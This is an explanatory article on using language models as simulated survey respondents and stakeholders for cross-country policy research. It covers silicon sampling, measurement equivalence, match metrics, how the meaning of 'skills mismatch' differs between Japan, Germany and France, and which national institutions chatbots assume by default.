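# Language models as simulated stakeholders across countries: how language and culture change their answers

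## Simulated stakeholders and the conditions for comparing countries

A simulated stakeholder is a large language model prompted to answer as a person, a professional group or an organisation with an interest in a policy. The model may stand in for a Polish factory worker, a Japanese teacher or a Portuguese employers' federation, and researchers treat its answers as a preview of what such people would say, or occasionally as a substitute for asking them. Jiang and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Social Perceptions with LLMs*, give the usual reasons: surveys of how people experience a policy are slow and expensive, their fixed questions are hard to adapt, and answers from different cultures are hard to compare.

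Language models make surveys cheaper and faster, but it is much less clear that they help researchers compare countries. A question about "skills mismatch", for instance, refers to different gaps and institutions in different countries, whether a person or a model answers it. Researchers who compare simulated Danes with simulated Greeks face the usual problems of cross-national surveys, as well as the question of whether the simulated respondents resemble real Danes and Greeks.

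### From text prediction to a persona

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Changing "come" to "eat" makes "bananas" more likely than "home". Persona prompting relies only on this effect of earlier words on the probabilities of later ones.

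When a model answers on a scale from 0 to 10, its whole answer may be a single token. Suppose it gives "5" a probability of 60%, "6" a probability of 30% and "7" a probability of 10%. If the software always takes the most probable token (a "temperature" of zero), every run produces "5". If it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities (a temperature of 1), the answers vary, and a thousand runs average about 5.5. Temperature can therefore change both the average and the spread of a simulated sample, even when the simulated culture stays the same.

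After its first training, a language model only continues text. Developers then use post-training to make it follow instructions and respond as an assistant. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) follows this process from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to the Tulu 3 models that other developers built on it. In supervised instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions with suitable responses. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards it on tasks whose answers a program can check.

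Post-training makes a model reliably return a single number when the prompt asks for one, but it also changes which number the model returns. Ziaei put questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of values, to these models for twelve countries. The standard deviation of the untuned model's answers was 1.22 times that of the human answers. After supervised instruction tuning, it fell to 0.59 times, while the share of answers that matched the real respondent's rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Some of the drop in standard deviation could come from the prompt format, since the untuned model received plain text to complete and the tuned models received a chat, but it stayed about as low in the later tuned versions.

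To turn such a model into a simulated respondent, the researcher describes someone and asks a question. A short prompt might read:

> Answer as the following person would. You live in Poland. You are a 47-year-old woman with a vocational certificate, and you work full time in a furniture factory. What do you think of the state of education in your country, from 0 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good)? Reply with one number.

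The description of the woman is the persona, "Poland" is the country label, and the prompt language is English. A researcher can vary the prompt language and the country label independently, by asking the same Polish worker the same question in Polish, or by deleting the sentence about Poland and keeping everything else the same. A model's cultural default is the pattern of answers it gives when no country is named.

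A simulated sample repeats this for many personas. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) took 685 real participants from each of the 30 countries in the European Social Survey and used a fixed rule to turn 20 facts about each participant into English sentences. Wang then put 42 survey questions to two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Because every persona is based on a real participant, each simulated answer can be compared with that person's own answer.

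The persona can also reveal the answers being tested. An earlier version of Wang's profiles contained seven facts that overlapped with the questions, including the number of people with whom the participant could discuss intimate matters. On that question, simulated and real answers correlated at 0.854 with the overlapping facts included and at 0.038 with them removed. A close match between a simulated sample and a survey is therefore weak evidence of accurate simulation until one has checked whether the prompt contained the answers.

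### The first simulated survey samples

Argyle and colleagues gave the method its present form in a 2023 article in *Political Analysis*, which has drawn more than 1,300 citations according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025). They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. For each participant in a large American election survey, they wrote a first-person backstory with details including race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. The backstory ended in an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and they recorded the probability the model gave to each candidate's name as the continuation. They called this procedure silicon sampling. It depends on what they called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which a model's associations between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances mirror those within human subgroups.

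Their case for the procedure is a small piece of probability. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. The share of people who vote a certain way is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories.

Text from the internet over-represents some kinds of people, so the mix of backstories implicit in a model, its P(B), is wrong for any real electorate. Silicon sampling replaces this mix with backstories from a representative survey. The other factor, P(V | B), still comes from the model, and the procedure does not correct it. In a study of several countries, the accuracy of the results depends mostly on this second factor. Even a perfectly representative list of Bulgarian personas will not produce accurate results if the model incorrectly predicts the views of, for example, a retired Bulgarian teacher.

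GPT-3 simulated American votes well. Its simulated Republican share was 39.1% in 2012, compared with 40.4% in the survey, 43.2% compared with 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% compared with 41.2% in 2020. Simulated votes matched individuals' reported votes in 85% to 89% of cases. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the backstories stated party and ideology, which together nearly determine how most Americans vote. Among pure independents, whose personas lacked such cues, agreement fell to between 53% and 62%, not far from chance.

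Argyle and colleagues also ran two tests that did not involve votes. In the first, 2,873 people judged short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans, and they thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists were written by humans. In the second, Argyle and colleagues gave the model a participant's answers to eleven survey questions and had it supply the twelfth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of association between questions differed from the human figure by only 0.026 on average. They said they had not evaluated whether the model's answers in this second test matched those of individual participants.

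Argyle and colleagues confined their claims to American politics and recommended simulated samples mainly for work before or alongside a human study, such as trying out question wordings. Others have been less careful about these limits. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results, in which simulations reproduced some outcomes faithfully, but other work found that they distorted groups and deviated across cultures. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quicker and a slower way of drawing samples from a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The quicker way was at least as good, but samples from both still diverged meaningfully from the human ones.

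### Respondents, roles and readers

Simulating survey respondents is the best-studied use of these models, largely because it is the easiest to check. The output is a number or a category, which researchers can often compare with real people's answers to the same survey question.

A ministry may instead want a model to play a professional or organisational role, such as a vocational teacher, a works council or a chamber of commerce. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, describe how researchers build such policy simulations. The researchers specify an environment (for example, economic indicators or compliance rates), model-driven agents that represent stakeholders, and rules for how the policy takes effect and how the agents adapt to it. Each agent responds to an incoming message and the current state of affairs with an action. The review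 counts validation among the main obstacles because checking a policy's predicted effects against the real world is so costly.

Organisations pose a separate difficulty because there may be no distribution of answers to match. An employers' federation reaches its position through internal bargaining, and a country may have only one such federation. Comparison with experts is sometimes the closest available check. *What Would an LLM Do?* (2025) compares models' choices among homelessness policies with those of specialists, for South Bend, Barcelona, Johannesburg and Macau.

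A language model can also read documents, a task that doesn't require it to play a stakeholder. It receives a text, such as a national skills strategy, and classifies, extracts or summarises the content. Its output can be checked against the work of a trained human coder given the same text and instructions, and errors are usually easier to identify than in a simulated opinion. Differences between countries enter through the text itself, for example through the name of a training institution that has no counterpart elsewhere.

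Projects often combine these uses. *AlignSurvey*, a benchmark that follows the stages of a social survey, includes both social role modelling and semi-structured interviews. A single prompt can ask a model to act as a Spanish trade union official, read a draft regulation and score it from 0 to 10, which combines reading, role-play and a survey scale. Good performance on one of these tasks is weak evidence of good performance on the others. For example, a model might summarise the regulation accurately but fail to predict how the union would vote.

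### What two countries' answers must have in common

Survey researchers knew long before language models that national averages can differ for reasons unrelated to opinion. *Advancing Comparative Research* (Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues, 2026) sets out several conditions for a valid comparison. The populations need the same definition. If "adolescent" means ages 10 to 16 in one country and 12 to 18 in another, the second will show more juvenile crime because older adolescents offend more. In a simulated sample, the list of personas takes the place of the population and needs to be defined just as consistently. The concept also needs the same meaning in each country. People in some cultures understand happiness as a personal achievement, and people in others understand it as connectedness with other people. Finally, the question has to measure the concept in the same way everywhere, which requires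 people in different countries to use the answer scale in the same way.

Equivalence is the name for the condition that a question measures the same thing, on the same scale, in each country. A simple model of a survey answer makes it exact:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer on the questionnaire, and η is the unobserved attitude or condition that the question is meant to measure. The loading λ is the number of scale points the answer changes when η increases by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer at η = 0, and ε is random error that averages out to zero. Each country may have its own τ and λ. The OECD working paper *Invariance analyses in large-scale studies* (van de Vijver, Avvisati and colleagues, 2019) describes three levels of equivalence in these terms, each stricter than the one before.

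Equivalence of concept, or configural invariance, holds when the same set of questions reflects the same η in every country. This alone is not enough to compare scores. Equivalence of scale unit, or metric invariance, also requires λ to be equal across countries. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether an extra unit of trust goes with the same increase in support for a policy. Equivalence of scale origin, or scalar invariance, requires τ to be equal as well, and only then can researchers compare averages. For example, Kelvin and Celsius share a unit but differ in origin, so a rise of ten degrees is the same on both scales, but 300 K is about the same temperature as 27 °C.

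The damage from unequal origins is easy to compute. If countries A and B share the same λ, the difference between their average answers is

x̄_A − x̄_B = (τ_A − τ_B) + λ(η̄_A − η̄_B)

Suppose average satisfaction with vocational training is the same in countries A and B (η̄ = 5), and λ = 1 in both. If τ is 0 in A but 1.5 in B, because people in B consider it rude to give a low mark, the survey reports 5 for A and 6.5 for B, and the whole 1.5-point gap is an artefact. The same mechanism can hide a real gap if τ is higher in the country where satisfaction is lower. A single question can't reveal the problem because a high τ and a high η lead to the same answer, so tests of equivalence need several questions on one concept.

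Taken at face value, self-reported health can make the least healthy population look the healthiest. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen on the Indian state of Kerala, which had the highest literacy and longevity in the country and also the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, a state with poor medical facilities and low life expectancy, had the lowest rate. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans.

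Researchers disagree about how strictly to test for equivalence. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, tests have frequently rejected equivalence across cultures. But the standard test requires exactly equal parameters, and in samples of many thousands it rejects equivalence over differences too small to matter. Van de Vijver and colleagues describe a looser method, called alignment, which lets τ and λ vary and looks for the solution with the fewest large differences. In their example, on willingness to admit immigrants, the strict model of equal origins fitted the European data poorly, yet both methods ranked Hungary first and Greece second in opposition to immigration. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), a reanalysis covering 68 countries and regions, was less reassuring because some ranks changed with the scoring method. A failed test is therefore a reason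 to check whether the conclusion holds under other methods, but it does not by itself make the ranking worthless.

Good practice starts with the questionnaire. In team translation, which the European Social Survey uses, two translators work independently, reconcile their versions with a reviewer, and leave disputed points to an adjudicator before the questions are tested on respondents. This catches many problems, but a faithful translation can still refer to different things in different countries. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a question about pride in the country's social security system that failed the test of equivalence. Follow-up questions showed that respondents in different countries had different systems in mind. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) notes that psychometricians therefore treat a translated questionnaire as a separate instrument until tests show otherwise. The same caution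 applies to models. In that study, simulated respondents' answers shifted by an average of 0.26 points per question on a rating scale between Lithuanian and English.

King and colleagues proposed measuring differences in scale use directly with anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate themselves and then several fictional people on the same scale. One set of vignettes concerns how much say a person has in what the government does. Alison lacks clean water, but her neighbours support an opposition candidate who is likely to win on the issue. Moses also lacks clean water, but he cannot vote and believes that no one in government cares. Moses has equally little say whoever rates him, so differences in his ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale. Suppose one respondent rates herself 3 and Moses 1, while another rates himself 3 and Moses 4. Both give themselves the same rating, but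 she places herself above Moses and he places himself below. Recoding each self-rating by its position among the vignettes captures this difference.

The method assumes that respondents use the scale the same way for the fictional people as for themselves, and that all respondents understand each vignette the same way. A respondent who reads a story about elections as one about personal connections violates the second assumption.

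The human survey used as a benchmark for simulated stakeholders may itself fail to meet the conditions for comparing countries. If so, a model that reproduces its national averages also reproduces their flaws. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites findings that value scales in the World Values Survey lack even equal units outside advanced post-industrial democracies, whereas the short values questionnaire in the European Social Survey does better.

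Equivalence must also hold between the humans and the model. A "7" from the model has to mean what a "7" from a respondent means, and Wang shows that this can depend even on whether the prompt labels the ends of the scale. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tests equivalence directly. Simulated answers to a psychological questionnaire came close to the human medians, but the relationships between answers fitted the questionnaire's intended four-part structure poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.827, when a good fit is conventionally above 0.95.

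### Measuring the match

Four measures describe how well simulated answers match surveyed ones. The between-country correlation is the Pearson correlation between countries' simulated and surveyed averages on one question. The level error is a country's simulated average minus its surveyed average. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means the spreads match. The between-country ratio uses national averages, and the within-country ratio uses the answers of respondents in one country. A ratio below 1 is called compression, and it means that the simulated countries or people are more alike than the real ones. Individual-level accuracy is the correlation between simulated and real answers across the respondents of one country.

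An invented example with three countries shows how far the measures can part.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed average | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Simulated average | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Level error | +2 | +0.5 | −1 | |

The simulation ranks the countries correctly, and the between-country correlation is exactly 1. The spread ratio is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, so the four-point gap between A and C shrinks to one point. If the policy question is whether satisfaction is above the midpoint of 5, the answer for country A is no in the survey but yes in the simulation. The average level error over the three countries is only +0.5 because the errors partly cancel, so a study that reported only this average would make the simulation look fairly accurate.

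The example follows a simple rule: each simulated average equals 5 + 0.25 times the surveyed one. That is the equation for a survey answer again, with the surveyed average in the place of η, an origin of 5 and a unit of 0.25. The model in the example knows the order and the relative spacing of the countries, and reports them on the wrong scale. A Pearson correlation cannot detect this, since it stays the same when one adds a constant to one set of numbers or multiplies them by a positive factor. Wang therefore also reports Lin's concordance coefficient, which penalises errors of level and spread:

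2 · cov(s, h) / [var(s) + var(h) + (s̄ − h̄)²]

where s stands for the simulated and h for the surveyed averages. In the example it comes to about 0.44.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found the same split between correlation and level in real results. Across the 27 member states of the European Union, averages simulated with Anthropic's Claude correlated with the surveyed averages at 0.653 on an index labelled "Use", but the simulated answers as a whole were too low. With OpenAI's GPT, the correlation on the same index was 0.185.

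A high correlation across countries means little when there are few countries. With three, a random ranking is perfect one time in six. Pooling questions with different answer scales can also inflate the correlation, because it rises when a model gives higher numbers on a scale from 0 to 10 than on one from 1 to 4, which has nothing to do with differences between countries. When Wang pooled all 42 questions for Qwen 2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.822, but the median for single questions was 0.443.

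Individual-level accuracy is independent of the national average and the within-country spread. Suppose three respondents in country A answer 2, 4 and 6, and their simulated counterparts answer 8, 6 and 4. The simulated average is 6, as in the table, and the within-country spread ratio is a perfect 1. But the individual-level accuracy is −1, because the model reverses the respondents' order of satisfaction. A study of which workers would object to a reform needs this measure, even if the national averages are accurate.

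Age, schooling and income predict most attitudes only weakly, so correlations near 1 are unrealistic here. To estimate how well such facts predict answers, Wang regressed the real European answers on five of them within each country. The median correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.21, which is a fairer benchmark than 1 for a model that receives little more than those facts in its prompt.

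## What "skills mismatch" means in different countries

"Skills mismatch" covers several gaps between what workers have and what jobs require. Statisticians measure these gaps with different questions, and a country can have a lot of one and little of another. The term's meaning also depends partly on national institutions, which determine, for example, who certifies a trade and whether a certificate entitles its holder to a certain wage. A model that answers as a German employer or a Japanese engineer may use the term in another country's sense, and the answer can still look sensible.

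### Kinds of mismatch

A trained bricklayer who now drives a delivery van can be mismatched in several ways. She is over-qualified because she has an upper secondary vocational certificate and the van job requires only compulsory schooling. She is over-skilled if her skills exceed what the job requires, though this depends partly on whether she counts everything she can do or only her driving. She is also mismatched by field of study because she trained in construction and works in transport. If her firm introduces route-planning software that she cannot use, she becomes under-skilled and her employer has a skill gap. A building firm that cannot find a bricklayer faces a skill shortage, which concerns vacancies rather than people already in jobs.

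The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, measures most of these gaps through its Survey of Adult Skills, which covered 31 countries and economies in 2022–23. *Outcomes of investment in skills*, a chapter of the OECD's 2024 report on the survey, gives the definitions. Workers say which qualification someone applying today would usually need to get their type of job. Those with a higher qualification are over-qualified, and those with a lower one are under-qualified. For skills, workers say whether their skills are higher than the job requires, match it, or include some that are lower and need further development. For field of study, statisticians compare each worker's occupation with a list of occupations that suit the field of their highest qualification, regardless of the worker's own view.

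Some details of these definitions affect countries unequally. The OECD treats all tertiary education as one level, so a worker with a doctorate in a job that needs a bachelor's degree counts as matched. It excludes people who followed general programmes from the field-of-study measure, and their share depends on how a country's schools divide pupils between general and vocational tracks. Of the three statements about skills, only the one about low skills refers to "some" skills, and a worker who is more skilled than the job requires in some respects and less skilled in others has to pick one statement.

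The International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which sets standards for national statistical offices, adopted guidelines on mismatch in 2018. The guidelines distinguish mainly between qualifications and skills, and count field of study as part of qualifications, along with level of education. They apply only to employed people, so if the bricklayer loses her van job, she drops out of these statistics even though her skills are now entirely unused.

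Employers' answers are counted by firm rather than by worker. In a separate OECD survey of firms, 54% in the Slovak Republic reported a skill gap in their workforce, followed by 37% in Italy, 32% in Portugal, 31% in the Netherlands and 27% in Hungary. Another 18% of firms in the Netherlands did not know whether they had a gap. A firm counts the same whether one employee lacks the needed skills or all of them do, and fewer than 5% of firms said most or all of their employees lacked them. A simulated employer and a simulated worker can therefore give very different figures for the same country without either being wrong.

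Researchers also disagree about how to establish what a job requires. They can ask the worker, look at which qualifications are common among people in the same occupation, or have experts list the requirements. For example, a hotel receptionist might have a bachelor's degree in a country where most receptionists have one. If she says that an applicant would need only a school-leaving certificate, she is over-qualified under the first method but matched under the second, because her degree is the norm. As more graduates take reception jobs, over-qualification can disappear from statistics based on the second method even though the work hasn't changed.

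### Japan at both ends of the ranking

In the OECD's 2023 results, Japan has the second-highest rate of over-qualification, the lowest rate of over-skilling and the second-highest rate of field-of-study mismatch.

| | Highest | Lowest | OECD average | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-qualified | England 37%, Japan 35%, Israel 34% | Flemish Region of Belgium, Singapore and Poland, 14% each | 23% | 35% |
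| Over-skilled | Israel 45%, United States 39%, Canada 36% | Japan 9%, Lithuania 17%, Finland 18% | 26% | 9% |
| Outside field of study | Korea 49%, Japan 46%, New Zealand 43% | Finland 29%, Croatia 31%, Netherlands 31% | 38% | 46% |

The gap in skills mismatch between Israel and Japan depends on the measure. The two countries are one percentage point apart on over-qualification and 36 points apart on over-skilling.

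A fourth measure is whether workers say their skills match their job. The country note on Japan in the OECD's *Survey of Adults Skills 2023* reports that 29% of Japanese workers say some of their skills fall short of what their job requires, compared with an OECD average of 10%. Japan's total skills mismatch, which adds over-skilling and under-skilling, is 38%, close to the OECD average of 36%. But most mismatched workers in Japan say they are under-skilled, while most across the OECD say they are over-skilled.

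The OECD offers several explanations for why over-qualification and over-skilling diverge. People in different countries may assess themselves differently, labour-market institutions differ, and even highly educated workers may not have trained in the skills their workplace needs.

Modest self-assessment fits part of the Japanese evidence. Adults in Japan scored above the OECD average in literacy, numeracy and problem solving, yet few consider themselves too skilled for their jobs. Fewer than 55% report high life satisfaction, against about three-quarters across the OECD. This is again the problem that people in different countries start from different points on the answer scale, and the OECD advises caution when comparing such self-ratings between countries. But about 30% of Japanese respondents report high political efficacy, the feeling that the political system gives people like them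 a say, compared with 19% across the OECD. In Finland, more than 85% report high life satisfaction, yet Finns, like the Japanese, are more likely to call themselves under-skilled than over-skilled. A general habit of modest answers can't explain all of this, though modesty about one's own skills might.

Under-skilled workers' answers to the follow-up question give a hint about the other explanations. In Japan, 42% of them say they need better computer or software skills, the same as the OECD average. But 40% mention teamwork or leadership, compared with 24% across the OECD. Diplomas don't usually certify teamwork or leadership, so an over-qualified worker can easily lack these skills.

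Changing a question's wording can make results impossible to compare, even within one country. The OECD revised its question on skills between the first round of the survey, in 2011–12, and the second, so it no longer compares its results from the two rounds. It does compare qualifications and fields of study, because those questions stayed nearly the same.

The choice of measure can also reverse a finding about countries. *Skill vs Education Types of Labour Mismatch and Their Association with Earnings* (Iakovlev, 2026) compared education-based and skill-based measures for 26 countries in the first round. Median earnings tended to be higher in countries with more under-educated workers but lower in countries with more under-skilled workers. Once Iakovlev controlled for unobserved differences, the two kinds of measure agreed much better. Over-education and over-skilling were both associated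 with lower wages, and under-education and under-skilling with higher wages. The choice of measure may therefore matter less for a study of workers than for a ranking of countries.

"How serious is skills mismatch in your country?" is a poor question to ask simulated stakeholders, at least if someone intends to check the answers. A model's answers could match the human ranking on over-skilling but not the one on over-qualification, and a researcher could report whichever comparison came out better.

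### English "skill" and the German *Beruf*

"Skills mismatch" is a difficult term because it covers several measures and because the words in its definitions, such as "skill" and "qualification", refer to different arrangements in different countries. Clarke and Winch (2006) even argue, in *A European skills framework?*, that German has no equivalent of the English concept of skill.

In Clarke and Winch's account, a skill in the English sense belongs to an individual and is tied to a task or a job. It is mainly manual or physical ability and need not rest on theory. Someone who has learned on site to lay bricks well is a skilled bricklayer if the employer thinks so, with or without a certificate, and having a certificate does not guarantee a particular wage. Clarke and Winch looked at the National Vocational Qualifications for scaffolders, which British bodies awarded for performance at work.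 The requirements for the two lower levels were mostly lists of tasks. Only the third level required a little theory, such as measuring and setting out a scaffold to a design.

The German counterpart of a skilled worker is *ein qualifizierter Arbeiter*, who has trained for a *Beruf*. This word is usually translated as "occupation", but a *Beruf* combines theoretical knowledge, practical abilities and a social identity. Unions and employers negotiate its content at industry level, and the state helps award the *Qualifikation* that certifies it. A bricklayer's training covers applied mathematics and physics, the structure of the industry, employment law, costs and environmental protection as well as laying bricks. The *Qualifikation* gives its holder a recognised status and a wage grade. According to Clarke and Winch, German employers pay for a worker's certified potential, whereas British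 employers pay for output in the job at hand.

The van driver from the start of this section has a different problem in each country. In England, she has a skill she isn't using, and if she is content with her pay, she may not think of this as a mismatch. In Germany, she has left her *Beruf* and lost the status and wage grade that her *Qualifikation* secured. Over-qualification, over-skilling and work outside one's field are easy to tell apart in the English case, but in the German case they are likely to occur together as parts of the same loss.

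Translators face the same problem. In a German version of the OECD's question, "skills" could become *Fähigkeiten*, which Clarke and Winch use for the general capacity that belongs to an occupation, or *Fertigkeiten*, which they use for specific abilities. The van driver might think of her whole training if she reads *Fähigkeiten*, and of handling a van if she reads *Fertigkeiten*. Team translation makes such choices explicit, but a researcher who has a model translate a prompt gets one of the two words and usually doesn't learn that there was an alternative.

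Clarke and Winch draw the contrast more sharply than usage supports. They acknowledge that British awarding bodies such as City and Guilds count some theoretical knowledge as part of skill. Many of their examples come from construction, and their account of British qualifications dates from 2006. They rely on documents and conceptual analysis, and did not ask workers how they understand the words. Their paper is therefore good evidence that German and British policy documents refer to different institutions, but weaker evidence of what a German worker has in mind when an interviewer asks about skills.

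### France and Japan

The French word *qualification* is closer in meaning to the German *Qualifikation* than to the English "qualification". Clarke and Winch quote a description of the French term as the connection between a credential, a job and a wage. The literal French for skills mismatch is *inadéquation des compétences*, but French debate is often about *déclassement*, which can mean working below the level of one's diploma or falling below the social position of one's parents. A simulated French graduate might talk about training when asked about *inadéquation des compétences* and about social decline when asked about *déclassement*. Translating both terms as "skills mismatch" in an English report would hide this difference.

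*A new approach to skills mismatch* (Brun-Schammé and Rey, 2021) also questions the usual way of measuring mismatch. It is a working paper from France Stratégie, then the French government's policy-analysis institute. The paper objects to self-reports because they depend on how people perceive their own skills and the demands of their occupation. The main alternative is to test workers and flag those whose scores differ a lot from those of others in the same occupation. The paper argues that a difference in scores is not enough to establish a mismatch. An accountant with weaker numeracy than other accountants may be in the wrong job, or may simply be a worse accountant.

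Brun-Schammé and Rey therefore speak of an "apparent" mismatch and also consider the worker's level and field of education, which employers can see when they hire. Using literacy and numeracy scores from 2012, they found an apparent mismatch for 29% of French workers in the occupations they studied. For 11% of workers, the score was unusual for the occupation but normal for someone with that training. For the other 18%, it was unusual for both, and mostly too low. Brun-Schammé and Rey estimate that about two-thirds of this second group, or about 12% of all the workers studied, are really over-skilled or under-skilled. They offer that estimate only as an order of magnitude, and some of the 11% may also be in the wrong job. Even so, a plausible French figure is well below 29%. The remedy also differs, because someone in the wrong job might do better in another one, while someone who performs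 poorly in the right job needs training.

Large Japanese employers have traditionally hired graduates into the firm rather than for a defined job, then trained them and moved them between posts. Japanese commentators call this "membership-type" employment, in contrast to the "job-type" employment common in Europe and the United States. This way of hiring makes the OECD's questions harder to answer. An employee who joined a company after a law degree, now works in logistics and will move to personnel next spring can say what it took to join the company, but can say less easily what it takes to get "this type of job", because nobody applies for it from outside.

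Hiring of this kind would help to explain why so many Japanese work outside their field, since the field mattered little when the firm chose them. It might also explain the high rate of under-skilling, as people who change posts every few years are often still learning the current one. It doesn't explain over-qualification as well. The OECD finds that, in Japan, workers in firms with up to ten employees are over 20 percentage points more likely to be over-qualified than similar workers in firms with 1,000 or more. If membership-type hiring were the main cause, one would expect more over-qualification in large firms, where such hiring is most typical. However, employees of large firms may say that their job requires a degree because the firm only takes graduates, even if the work itself does not require one. They would then not be counted as over-qualified, and the figure would partly measure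 recruitment policy. The OECD's country note doesn't test either idea, so the link between Japanese hiring and Japanese mismatch rates remains a reasonable conjecture.

### A causal map drawn from simulated interviews

*Modeling and Visualization Reasoning for Stakeholders in Education and Industry Integration Systems* (Meng, 2025) uses a language model to study skills mismatch through simulated stakeholders. Meng started from three real Chinese interviews, one each with a company, a school and a student, then generated 15 simulated ones in Chinese, five for each kind of stakeholder. Meng names GPT-4 and GPT-4o as examples of suitable models. In one interview, a vice-president of a manufacturing firm complains that many frontline employees don't know the new control system of an automated assembly line. In another, a student intern has to configure production software that the course covered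 only on paper.

Annotators and a model then marked 127 variables in the text, such as "skill mismatch" and "policy gap", and extracted about 820 statements of the form "A leads to B" or "A inhibits B". These formed a network, with variables as points and statements as arrows. In several of the resulting maps, skill mismatch or a "skill gap" is at the centre. Meng also describes a loop in which a mismatch in the system causes frustration, which lowers participation, which produces a skills gap, which worsens the original mismatch.

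The central position of skill mismatch is hard to interpret because Meng put the idea into the prompts. Every simulated interview had a theme, and "skill matching" was one of the three. The keywords for individual interviews included "skill adaptation", "talent disconnection" and "skill gap". A model given such keywords will write about mismatched skills. Two other maps in the same paper have "system mismatch" or "system misalignment" at the centre instead, and Meng doesn't explain why one map should be believed over another. The size of the material is also uncertain. The paper reports 15 dialogues with 41,597 words in one place and 21 scenarios with about 28,000 tokens in another, while the interviews in the appendix run to a few sentences each.

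Meng reports several checks, but not the one that would matter most, a comparison with a larger set of real interviews coded in the same way. Repeated runs of the same prompt produced similar variables, with an agreement coefficient of 0.83, so the model is consistent. Five experts gave the dialogues an average of 4.35 out of 5 for realism. In a third test, 87.6% of the arrows agreed with causal links that experts had marked, compared with 31.4% in a randomly wired network, which is a very low bar.

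An arrow on such a map means that the generated text contains a causal claim. The procedure never varies a cause and observes the effect, so the loop isn't evidence that frustration leads to a skills gap in any actual college. The map is still useful as a list of things to ask about. For example, one simulated factory manager complains that approval for a joint project with a vocational school took half a year, and an interviewer could ask real managers about that. The map would be more informative if Meng removed skills from the themes and keywords and asked only about cooperation between schools and firms. If skill mismatch still came out at the centre, we could at least conclude that the model strongly associates it with such cooperation.

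Meng concedes that the system works only in Chinese, and that "skills mismatch" may refer to different institutions in French or Japanese. The proposed remedy is to map variables between languages. The evidence from Germany, France and Japan suggests that this could make the problem worse. Attaching *déclassement*, *inadéquation des compétences* and their Japanese counterparts to a single point requires assuming that they mean the same thing, and the finished map would then seem to confirm that the same problem is central everywhere.

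### Which country's institutions models assume

Meng knew which country the interviews were about, but when a prompt names no country, the model may assume one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested this with 60 short topics, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in matching English and Chinese versions. They gave the topics to four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1-8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded whether each relied on one country's institutions, compared several countries', or discussed the topic generally. A second coder checked 150 of the answers and agreed with the annotator on 83%.

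Without further instructions, about 24% of the answers to English prompts relied on American institutions, and about 51% of the answers to Chinese prompts relied on Chinese ones. Most of the other answers to English prompts compared countries or kept to general principles. Wang and Suresh then added an instruction to give only one answer. The American share for English prompts rose to 74.5%, while the Chinese share for Chinese prompts hardly changed, at 53.3%. The language of the prompt shifted answers in the same direction in all seven models, even when it was not the main language of the model's developer. With Chinese prompts, the American models almost never described American institutions.

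The added instruction is the most relevant part for simulated stakeholders, because when a prompt ends in "Reply with one number", the model can't compare countries or ask which one the user means. If models behave as they did in this test, many English prompts without a country label would return an American's answer, or at least an answer about American institutions. A reader could notice this in a written reply that mentioned the American tax authority, but not in a reply of "6". Wang and Suresh did not test numerical answers, so this is an extrapolation. It is easy to check by asking the model afterwards which institutions its answer was about, or better, by comparing its answers with and without a country label.

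Wang and Suresh's design does not fully separate the effect of language from the effect of country, because the prompts hint at a country without naming it. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and the English prompts use the American spelling "labor". Wang and Suresh do not claim to have isolated language from translated wording or from hidden instructions that a provider may add.

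Real users' questions produce a much lower rate. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 English questions that people had put to chatbots, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answer them. Another model, which they had checked against human judgements, judged that about 9% of answers written without web search, and 13% of those written with it, assumed American laws, institutions or norms without any cue in the question. Of the three models, only Gemini improved significantly with search. The difference from Wang and Suresh's results probably has more to do with the questions than with the models. Many of the real questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have much the same answer in every country, whereas all 60 of Wang and Suresh's topics depend on national rules. Questions about training systems and labour markets are much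 more like Wang and Suresh's.

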